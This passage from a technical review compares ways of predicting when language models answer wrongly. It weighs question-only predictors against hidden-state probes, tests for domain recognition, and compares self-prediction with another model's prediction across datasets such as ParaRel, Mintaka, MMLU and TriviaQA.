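| Mintaka | Same | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.649 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, without yes-or-no and numerical questions | Same | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.646 | 0.720 |
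| Mintaka, without yes-or-no and numerical questions | New | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.755 |
| Explain | Same | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.495 | 0.629 |
| Explain | New | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.506 | 0.623 |

The ParaRel result is the clearest. On relations from its training data, the question-only predictor came within about 0.06 of the probe. On new relations it fell to 0.576, not far above chance, which suggests that it had mostly learned how often LLaMA is right on particular relations. The probe fell by 0.18 but still scored 0.703, so it had learned something that carries over to other relations. The pattern was sharper with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, where the question-only predictor fell from 0.860 to 0.533 and the probe from 0.899 to 0.687.

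On new relations, the one-word confidence score had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.731 vs. 0.703). Training data affects the score's AUROC only through the choice of how many candidate tokens to average, so the score doesn't depend on learned base rates that could be wrong for new relations.

However, the ParaRel split appears to change only the test questions, and the new ones may be harder to rank for any method. The two confidence scores give conflicting evidence on this. The ordinary score fell from 0.710 to 0.595, although it doesn't rely on stored base rates, while the one-word version rose. Training a question-only predictor on the new relations as well would settle the matter. If it reached 0.8 there, the fall to 0.576 would be due to unfamiliarity rather than harder questions.

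Non-overlapping domains don't rule out domain recognition either. The test set pools 16 relations with different base rates, and a predictor could give low scores to any relation that resembles a hard one from training. A confidence score can separate two domains even though it is a single number, which Seo and colleagues argue leaves little room for information about the question. In the 2020 experiment, for example, MaxProb was lower on average for unfamiliar questions than for SQuAD questions. Computing AUROC within each relation would remove this problem, and the data already include the relation labels.

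On Mintaka, the predictors were trained on questions about books, films, music and sport, and tested on geography, history, politics and video games. The question-only predictor's score fell by only 0.025, so its modest score there depended little on the base rates of particular subjects. The probe's score fell by 0.029 even though both confidence scores rose, which suggests that the new subjects were easier to rank and that the probe's real loss was larger.

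The Mintaka split also removed half the subjects from the training data. A probe might do worse on history because it never learned from history questions, not because it relied on a shortcut. The smaller training set probably matters less, since Srey and colleagues found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 examples. Training on the same number of questions drawn from all eight subjects would separate the effect of having fewer subjects from the effect of having fewer examples.

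Seo and colleagues built the Explain dataset, whose questions call for long answers. Every question reads "Please give me an explanation about", followed by a name from Mintaka. Only the name varies, so the question-only predictor's score of 0.694 must come from the name, perhaps from what kind of thing it refers to or how famous that thing is. The probe's score fell from 0.847 to 0.686 on new domains, its largest drop apart from ParaRel. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes on hidden states generalize poorly when answers are long.

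### What the subtraction measures

Seo and colleagues estimate the model-side contribution by subtracting the question-only AUROC from the probe's. This assumes that the AUROCs of the two kinds of information add up, which they generally don't. In the earlier two-domain example, the AUROC was 0.71 for the domain alone, 0.70 for a sign of answer quality alone, and 0.79 for both together. Subtracting the domain's AUROC from the combined AUROC leaves 0.08 for the sign of answer quality, although its own AUROC is 0.20 above chance.

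Seo and colleagues present the subtraction as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method for dividing credit among contributors. A full Shapley value averages what a source adds over every possible order of the sources. The sign adds 0.20 if it comes before the domain and 0.08 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.14. Seo and colleagues' measure uses only the second order, so it captures only how much the hidden state improves on what the sentence embedding already gives.

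This affects one of their main conclusions, that the probe makes more use of model-side information when question-side effects shrink. They infer this from a growing gap, and on ParaRel the gap does grow, from 0.06 to 0.13. But a predictor that starts at 0.826 has much less room to improve than one that starts at 0.576. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the probe's gain was 35% on the old relations and 30% on the new ones. The conclusion holds for the absolute gain but not for the relative one, and I see no principled reason to prefer either measure.

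It does not hold on either of the other two datasets. The paper reports a gap of 8.54 points for the original Mintaka, but its scores of 77.09 and 66.67 differ by 10.42. With that correction, Mintaka's gap stays between 10 and 12 points in all three versions. On Explain, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 7.

### What a sentence embedding captures

Besides the domain, a sentence embedding can reflect how complicated a question is or how well known the person it mentions is, and both can affect whether a model answers correctly. If the embedding identifies the domain well, the question-only score is therefore closer to an upper limit on how well domain recognition alone predicts errors than to a measurement of it.

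In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained question-only predictors on TriviaQA, using embeddings from a large OpenAI text model, and tested them on questions that all asked what year a notable person was born. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.72 across six answering models. Every test question had the same source and nearly the same wording, so the predictors must have used something about the people, such as their fame, occupation or country.

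Seo and colleagues expect difficulty to matter little within one dataset, because its questions tend to be about equally complex. In Zhou and colleagues' results on mathematics, however, most of the success of their certainty measure came from telling hard questions from easy ones in the same dataset.

A small embedding can miss things about the question that a large model represents. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes on Llama 3.1 8B could identify the kind of capability a query called for, using 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes were right about 79% of the time on the property being tested, compared with about 62% for the stronger text-based classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings. The capability a query calls for is a fact about the query, so a hidden state can outperform a sentence embedding without containing anything about the model's own knowledge.

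Better embeddings can also close the gap. On TriviaQA, the question-only predictor of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did better than their hidden-state probe for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the question-only predictor scored 0.852 and the probe 0.804. Their probe was deliberately simple, using only the direction from the average hidden state before wrong answers to the average before right ones, and a stronger probe might have done better. When they applied both predictors to the birth-year questions, the simple probe did better for all six models. The TriviaQA result still shows that the gap depends on the choice of embedding and probe.

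### Whether difficulty is a shortcut

Recognizing hard questions helps a system decide when to abstain, so difficulty is arguably a real sign of error, and counting it as a question-side shortcut makes the probe look worse than it is. But a difficulty signal, like a domain's base rate, can become outdated when the answering model improves.

A predictor may learn how hard a question is for people rather than for the model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used problems from American school mathematics competitions with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Their linear probes, applied to hidden states recorded before the model wrote anything, predicted the human ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. The probes predicted the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64, but better than a classifier that counted the words in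 the problem, at 0.25 to 0.47.

For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty ratings did, at every level of reasoning effort. The difference between what humans rated as hard and what the model found hard also grew as the model reasoned for longer. A probe can therefore learn which problems are hard for a particular model. Under Seo and colleagues' definition, this is model-side information, even though it concerns the question rather than a particular answer.

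The probes did not always beat simple features. The linear probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an average AUROC of 0.84 across three mathematics datasets, compared with 0.64 for word counts and 0.61 for question length. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length had an AUROC of 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions on a logic task, so question difficulty cannot explain the result. After reading only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A second language model, fine-tuned to read the same tokens as plain text, did about as well on a further set of questions. The early reasoning therefore did contain signs of a coming error, but much of this could be detected from the text without access to the hidden states.

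### What hidden states add to simpler signals

Several studies from October and November 2026 test how much a probe improves on everything a developer could measure without it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They looked for the step at which long reasoning became unrecoverable, meaning almost no continuation from there reached the right answer.

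The simplest baseline was a length rule, which always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the way through. It works because these failures come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way. A probe trained to find the step did no better than this rule in any of 10 runs on the smaller model, but an average of several probes beat it in one of two training set-ups. The labels were noisy because they came from at most 16 continuations per step, so the results may understate how well the probes can do.

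This result bears only slightly on question answering, because the length rule predicts where reasoning failed, not whether the answer is wrong. In predicting wrong answers, the probe of Subhnil and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used 11 features of the written reasoning. The gain was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 they had decided in advance would be worthwhile. Short factual answers provide far less text to work with. Length can still matter when answers are free-form. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong responses tend to be longer, and that response length alone often does as well as more complex detectors.

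Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a stronger baseline for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions. It combined the question, the answer, the answer's length and format, token probabilities, and agreement among repeated answers. They then added hidden states and measured the change in AUROC.

| Task | Answering model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both |
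|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling an identifier | Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recalling an identifier | Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalog number. Hidden states added almost nothing on this task, but it counts an answer as an error only if the number does not exist, so a real number for the wrong technique counts as correct. The same numbers also appear in the training and test data, and for Qwen a classifier given only the number reached 0.983. It could do this largely by memorizing which numbers are real.

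The multiple-choice task is closer to ordinary question answering. Adding hidden states to the baseline raised its score by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included the model's full explanation as well as the option it chose. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the token probabilities and repeated answers from the baseline, its score dropped to 0.568 for Qwen, while the hidden states alone scored 0.829. In a set of questions on one subject, the wording of the question and answer was therefore a weak predictor of errors. The hidden states predicted errors much better, but most of the information they provided was also in the output probabilities. The baseline represented text only as counts of words and letter sequences, and a better representation might have predicted more of the errors.

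The closest test on general factual questions is in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026). Kazei compared the accuracy of probes with that of four question-only baselines, which used the question's words, simple numerical features, its domain and its expected difficulty. Each probe had to beat the best of the four.

On a new set of 784 questions called ConfabQA, Qwen3-1.7B got 62% of well-known facts right, 33% of obscure ones, and 19% of those about events after its training data ended. By the pair-counting method used earlier, a score based only on these three categories would have an AUROC of 0.68. The probe beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points overall but did 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions. Kazei kept the best result from 29 layers of the model, which slightly favors the probe, so gains this small may not reflect a real advantage.

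Results on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, depended on the answering model. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the probe beat the best baseline by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The gain was only 5.8 points for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size does not explain the difference. Refusals, which a probe might find easy to predict, do not explain it either, because about 83% of Llama's advantage remained without them.

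For Llama, that is strong evidence that the probe used more than the type of question, because the baselines already had the question's words as input. Kazei points to a possible cause, a stage of Llama 3's training that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. If this explanation is right, how much a probe can learn about errors depends partly on the answering model's training.

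## Predicting one's own errors and another model's

When a probe outperforms a small sentence embedding, as in the tests of Seo and colleagues, the advantage may come from information private to the answering model or just from a richer representation of the question. Replacing the embedding with a second large language model helps to separate these explanations. Researchers build the same kind of predictor on models A and B, and train both on the same graded answers from A. If B's predictor predicts A's errors as well as A's own predictor does, the task requires nothing private to A. Features of the question, possibly including its domain, may be enough.

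*Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this comparison the standard test for privileged access and applies it to predictions of behavior instead of correctness. Qwen3-8B learned to predict Llama-3.1-8B's behavior as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, and the reverse was also true. Earlier results of this kind were mixed.

The comparison has to cover both models' errors. If model A's predictor does better than model B's on A's errors, A may simply be the better model, in which case its predictor should also do better on B's errors. If each model has a private signal about its own errors, its predictor should have an advantage on those errors, after adjusting for how good each predictor is in general.

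### Two models and the same exam questions

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran the test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The answering models wrote free-form responses averaging about 200 tokens, and a judge model with access to the correct answers graded them. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to predict the grades.

Without seeing any response, Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so a predictor that always outputs "right" would do about as well. The AUROCs are more informative, and they also show no advantage for Llama in predicting its own correctness, with 0.747 for Llama's predictor and 0.753 for Qwen's. On Qwen's errors, however, Qwen's own predictor did better than Llama's, with an AUROC of 0.763 compared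 with 0.732.

Averaging the two directions removes any general advantage one predictor has over the other. The table uses this averaging for every pair for which Xiao and colleagues report all four AUROCs.

| Pair of models | Predictor's input | Own errors | Other model's errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | 0.755 | 0.742 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
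| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and response | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question and response | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |

With only the question as input, each pair shows a slight advantage for self-prediction. The test sets have about 3,500 questions, and the differences could be noise. Still, it is safer to conclude that the models have "little" private information than that they have none, and Xiao and colleagues also use "little" to describe their result.

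When the predictor also reads the response, the difference reverses, and self-prediction does worse on average over both directions. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-72B's success here to its greater knowledge of the subject, but that would not explain the average. A likely reason is that the same false information that produced a model's wrong answer often leads it to judge that answer correct. Their tests without any training fit this explanation. Of five models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, but it did worse on its own (0.794) than on any other model's (0.819 to 0.844).

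### One predictor for eight models

If predicting errors needs little private information, one predictor should be able to predict the errors of many models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the pooled MMLU records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and included the name of the answering model in each prompt. They call the result a generalized correctness model. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each model's records.

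The pooled predictor did better for all eight models, with an average AUROC of 0.866 against 0.825. On Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, it also did better than a predictor trained on that model's own record (0.876 against 0.853). Part of the gain comes from more training. When both kinds of predictor trained until they stopped improving, the gap for Llama3.1-8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. With at most 5% of released answers wrong, the pooled predictor gave Llama3-70B 30.0% more coverage than the model's own stated confidence did.

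Xiao and colleagues retrained the predictor with less input to see what it relies on. They first cut the response down to the letter of the chosen option, which removes its wording and reasoning, and then removed the letter too. The table shows the AUROC for predicting Llama3.1-8B's errors.

| Predictor's input | Trained on Llama3.1-8B's record | Trained on eight records |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |
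| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |

The pooled predictor gets most of its score above chance from the question alone. Adding the chosen option raises the score by 0.071, since a predictor with knowledge of the subject can check whether the option is right. Adding the wording raises it by another 0.038. The answering model's name matters much less. Removing it lowered the score of the version that reads the chosen option only from 0.852 to 0.847.

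The question-only score of 0.781 could well reflect domain recognition, since MMLU covers 57 subjects. Pooling eight records would improve the predictor's estimates of each subject's base rate, provided the models find the same subjects hard. Xiao and colleagues suggest that they partly do, noting that accuracy varied little across models in 10 subjects.

They don't report any predictor's AUROC by subject, though, so we can't tell how much of the 0.781 comes from recognizing hard subjects and how much from recognizing hard questions within a subject. Calculating AUROC by subject would only require regrouping the test questions, without any new training.

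In another of their experiments, the answering model's record on similar questions did help predict its errors. They gave Qwen3-32B, without training it, the five most similar questions from that record, along with the responses and marks. This raised its AUROC for predicting Gemma3-27B's errors from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve with the same examples.

### From MMLU to TriviaQA

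Xiao and colleagues also applied the predictor trained on MMLU to Llama3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers. It had an AUROC of 0.896, while a predictor trained on TriviaQA had 0.895. The MMLU predictor's probabilities were much less accurate, with an expected calibration error of 0.105 against 0.023. They then set aside 5% of the TriviaQA record, about 700 marked answers, to fit a smooth curve from the predictor's scores to the observed share of correct answers. This reduced the calibration error to 0.031 and left the AUROC at 0.896.

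A change of base rate would produce this combination. Suppose the scores of right answers have the same distribution in both datasets, as do the scores of wrong ones, but the share of right answers changes from *a* to *b*. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability for each answer then follows from

new odds = old odds × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] / [*a*/(1 − *a*)]

If the answering model gets 50% right in the old dataset and 80% in the new one, the odds of being right are multiplied by 4 for every answer. An answer that scored 0.5 should now score 0.8, and one that scored 0.8 should score 0.94. Every probability is wrong until someone refits it, but their order stays the same, and so does the AUROC. A few hundred marked answers are enough for the refit because it only estimates a simple curve and reuses what the abstention model has already learned about wrong answers.

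Base rates may be only part of the explanation. MMLU questions come with four answer options and TriviaQA questions with none, so the predictor's scores could also be too extreme, or not extreme enough, on the new dataset. A fitted curve corrects this as well. Whatever the cause, the old threshold will probably be wrong on a new dataset, as it was when Terven and colleagues moved their predictor to NQ-Open.

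Training on both datasets did not fully replace the refit. A predictor trained on the MMLU and TriviaQA records together ranked Llama3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers slightly better than one trained on the TriviaQA records alone (0.910 against 0.905), but its calibration error was higher (0.046 against 0.029).

### Questions on which two models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons like these can miss a private signal. In their experiments, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on one model's hidden states can therefore predict the other model's errors by detecting the first model's errors.

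One model's correctness can be a strong predictor of another's. Suppose that models A and B each answer half of the questions correctly, and that they are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. A score that records only whether B was right then has an AUROC of 0.80 for A's correctness, although it uses no information from A. A probe on A's own states would have to exceed 0.80 for this comparison to reveal a signal private to A.

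Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, recorded at the end of the question, before any answer. They compared each model's own probe with outside probes, which were trained on the states of the other models and of a large embedding model. On the full datasets, only Gemma-2-9B's own probe beat the best outside probe on factual questions. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for the other two models, so its advantage seems to come from representing questions better in general.

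They then scored the same trained probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on each model's own states minus that of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers. These figures come from a version of the experiment that includes a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Answering model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
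|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On the three factual datasets, 11 of the 12 differences favor the model's own states, and nine are statistically significant. On MATH, a set of competition problems, all four differences are slightly negative. GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, showed no private advantage either, but that result is much less certain because each pair of the three smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions.

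These advantages are small, and the probes score close to chance on such questions. Ashuach and colleagues also express each difference as a share of the outside probe's distance from a perfect score, so the AUROCs can be calculated. Gemma's lead of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of that distance, so the outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. In the 11 cases with a lead, the model's own probe scored between roughly 0.48 and 0.57. The same probes scored 0.71 to 0.80 on the full factual datasets, so almost everything they had learned about errors was common to the models.

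Even the small lead may overstate the private signal, because of how the questions were chosen. If B's states reflect whether B will succeed, they normally help predict whether A will, since the two usually succeed together. On these questions A is right exactly when B is wrong, so the same information lowers the outside probe's score. A lead still suggests that at least one of the models carries a private signal, but its size reflects this lowered score as well as the advantage of using A's own states.

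Ashuach and colleagues address a different objection, that questions near the limit of a model's knowledge might alter the hidden states in ways that favor its own probe. They argue that such a shift should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. But the handicap from selecting disagreements would also make the outside probes lose more.

On factual questions, the lead is about zero in the network's early layers, becomes reliably positive a quarter to two-fifths of the way through, and grows from there. At each probe's best layer, it reaches 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA. On mathematics questions, there is no consistent lead at any depth. Ashuach and colleagues connect the factual pattern to the retrieval of facts, which builds up over the middle layers. The pattern is also some evidence against the idea that the private signal is really the subject of the question,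 since the early layers should already represent the subject.

Timing may explain the contrast with mathematics. A model can recall a fact while it reads the question, but whether it solves a long problem depends partly on steps it has not yet taken. The model-specific difficulty that Lugoloobi and colleagues found in mathematics doesn't conflict with this result, because they compared their probe with human ratings, and a probe on another model's states might have learned the same thing from the same record.

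In a separate experiment, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns. The model read only "This text discusses" followed by the list, and a probe on its hidden states predicted whether it had answered the original question correctly. This probe kept 75.0% of the original probe's above-chance performance on TriviaQA, 73.5% on HotpotQA and 53.7% on Mintaka. It kept 75.6% on MATH, probably because words like "eigenvalue" reveal the topic. On GSM1K it fell to chance, as expected if success there depends on the structure of the calculation.

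The result is consistent with domain recognition, but the model has learned about some people and places and not others, so a name can also separate right answers from wrong ones within one field.

### Shared and particular weaknesses

A predictor can use a question's domain to guess which of two models answered it correctly, even though both models answered the same question. Suppose model A gets 80% of sport questions and 40% of chemistry questions right, model B gets 40% and 80% right, and their errors are independent within each subject. When only one model is right, it is A in six out of seven sport questions and one out of seven chemistry questions. With equally many questions on each subject, a score based only on the subject predicts which model is right in these cases with an AUROC of 0.86.

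Probes on either model's states could learn this pattern, because both are trained on whether A's answers are correct. The pattern alone would therefore not give A's own probe an advantage. The AUROCs near 0.5 also suggest that such opposite weaknesses have little effect in the data of Ashuach and colleagues, although probes trained mostly on questions where the models agree may detect them poorly.

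In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) examine how far models share weaknesses. They tested models that answer questions about images, using tasks such as counting objects and judging distance. The other models' average accuracy correctly predicted which of two kinds of task was harder for a given model 94% of the time, with each pair weighted by the difference in accuracy. The models' own advance predictions, averaged over 26 open models, were correct 52% of the time.

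If language models are similar, their error rates in each domain are largely the same. A predictor built on model B would then recognize model A's hard domains as well as one built on A. Domain recognition would therefore lead the two predictors to perform equally well, but so would a tendency for both models to find the same questions hard within each domain.

Kim and Moon also isolated the part of each model's accuracy that the other models' average did not explain. The models' advance predictions correlated only weakly with this part (0.12 on average, with an uncertainty interval that included zero). Kim and Moon fine-tuned three models, each on its own past accuracy. These models learned to predict their overall accuracy, but not to reliably predict which unfamiliar kinds of task they would do poorly on.

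A better signal appeared once the models started answering. The average probability that a model gave its own answers, on five unmarked questions of each kind, correlated at 0.26 with its particular strengths and weaknesses. Other models' probabilities on the same questions had a correlation of about zero. This method finds a modest private signal and avoids the handicap described above, because it doesn't select questions by disagreement. But the signal concerns whole kinds of task, and doesn't show that the probabilities separate right from wrong answers within one kind.

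### Recall of knowledge and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that the factual signal in hidden states mainly reflects whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, which often coincides with being right. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person produces a guess, and its hidden states reflect the lack of recall. But a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", through much the same process that would give a correct answer about where he studied.

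They tested this with 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's output changed. If the output changed by more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the person. Otherwise, they classed it as unassociated. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well three scores separated each kind of error from correct answers.

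| Score | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The predictor in the last row uses only page views and needs no access to the model. It can identify most of the errors that come from ignorance, because language models tend to know about the same famous people. This overlap would also explain why another model's hidden states predict errors so well, and why so little predictive power remains when two models disagree.

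The weakness on associated errors would barely show in an overall AUROC. They make up only 16% of Llama's errors, so a score of 0.69 on them and 0.93 on other errors would average to about 0.89 if the test kept the natural proportions. Associated errors are more common for well-known people, whom users probably ask about more often. They made up 14% of answers in the group with the most page views and 1% in the group with the fewest.

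Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. Training on associated errors instead raised that 28% only to 33%.

The result is partly circular. The sorting rule counts an error as associated if it relies on the person's name at least as much as correct answers do on average, so a probe that detects this reliance could hardly tell associated errors from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention measurements, and point out that other parts of the network gave similar results. The probe's 0.69 is also well above chance, so the hidden states contained some information about errors beyond the recall signal. The probes were also trained and tested on the four relations together, so part of the 0.93 could come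 from differences in base rates between relations.

If they are right, a probe on hidden states does more than recognize the domain, because it can distinguish a famous person from an obscure one when the questions are otherwise identical. By the definition used so far, this is a limited form of error detection that misses cases where the model confidently recalls the wrong thing.

### Reading the answer

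A predictor can detect errors without private information, just as a chemist can mark a student's exam without access to the student's thoughts. Xiao and colleagues' predictor appears to work partly like this. It improves when its input includes the chosen option, performs almost as well without being told which model chose it, and ranks TriviaQA answers very well after training only on MMLU. Base rates learned from exam subjects would probably not transfer so well to trivia, though some topics occur in both.

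If A's and B's predictors perform equally well, this is therefore only weak evidence of domain recognition when both have access to the answer. The evidence is stronger when both have only the question, because only the domain and other features of the question could then explain the result.

The text of an answer can help a predictor detect errors even without knowledge of the subject. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible text predicted errors in a model's own answers at least as well as probes on the model's hidden states. It also reports that crude rules for grading answers can create a probe signal unrelated to knowledge, which can persist when the probe is applied to new data.

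To remove such clues, the same study used a task in which an ant moves around a grid and a proposed answer gives its final position. The wrong answers were the true endpoints of other paths, so the answer alone did not indicate whether it was right, and a control given only the answer scored exactly 0.500. A probe on the model's hidden states scored 0.70 on short paths, which the model could partly track, and only 0.58 on paths too long for it to track.

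## Error probes moved to a new dataset

Researchers often test for domain recognition by training a predictor on one dataset and measuring its AUROC on another. Base rates memorized from the training datasets don't help distinguish between questions from a single new dataset, so a predictor that still ranks right answers above wrong ones must have learned something else. The MMLU predictor of Xiao and colleagues passed this test on TriviaQA, but the question-only predictor of Seo and colleagues scored close to chance on new ParaRel relations.

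Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. The AUROC could fall to about 0.5 because the predictor learned base rates that don't apply to the new dataset, or because it learned a real sign of error that takes another form there. For example, a long answer might suggest guessing in trivia but careful work in mathematics.

### From trivia to arithmetic, stories and code

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early version of the test. They fine-tuned a language model with 52 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, the chance that it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and marked each one right or wrong to make the training labels. They tested the predictor on arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a story), writing Python functions and GSM8K. They also trained a second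 predictor on all of these except GSM8K. In the scores below, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. A lower Brier score is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
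| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia predictor ranked questions better than chance on every new task, though only slightly on LAMBADA and GSM8K. It scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but that dataset pools 19 kinds of problem, from adding one-digit numbers to multiplying three-digit ones, so a predictor could do well just by giving lower scores to problems with longer numbers.

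Calibration was much worse, with the predictor mostly underconfident on new tasks. On LAMBADA its scores were so uniformly low that its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. If its confidence had been constant and near zero, that Brier score would mean the model answered roughly 43% of the questions correctly. At a constant confidence of 0.2, it would mean about 65%. A domain recognizer would behave this way if it gave a low score to anything unlike trivia.

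GSM8K is the only task that neither predictor was trained on. More varied training improved the ranking there but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

Another of their experiments is better evidence against domain recognition, because it changes what the model can answer without changing the question. The predictor gave the model an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the figure rose to 78%, although the predictor had trained only on bare questions. On GSM8K problems, correct hints raised the score more than incorrect ones did, and hints copied from other problems lowered it, so extra text alone doesn't explain such rises. The incorrect hints still partly misled the predictor.

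They also checked whether the predictor measured only general difficulty, using two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On TriviaQA questions that only one of the two answered correctly, each model's average score was about 0.06 higher on the questions it got right. This agrees with the small private signal that Ashuach and colleagues later found.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

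Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with right and wrong answers. A language model read a question followed by one of the answers, and the probe used the hidden state at the last token. Every question appeared with both a right and a wrong answer, so a score that depended only on the question, such as its subject or difficulty, would have an AUROC of 0.5. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

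Across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. They did badly on other datasets. For the eight models tested for transfer, each model's average AUROC over science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER) was between 0.39 and 0.66.

Every subject had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so these probes could not have learned the subjects' base rates. Their failure shows that a probe can transfer poorly even when recognizing the domain could not have helped it in training. Similarly poor transfer in another experiment is therefore weak evidence that a probe relied on the domain.

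Cho and colleagues explain the failure by the direction of the signal. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a list of weights *w*. Let *δ* be the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers in the new dataset. If the two groups of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation *s*, then

AUROC = Φ(*w*·*δ* / (*s*√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes *w*·*δ* large on the old dataset. On a new one, *δ* may be just as long and point elsewhere. If it is perpendicular to *w*, AUROC is 0.5, and if it points partly the opposite way, AUROC is below 0.5.

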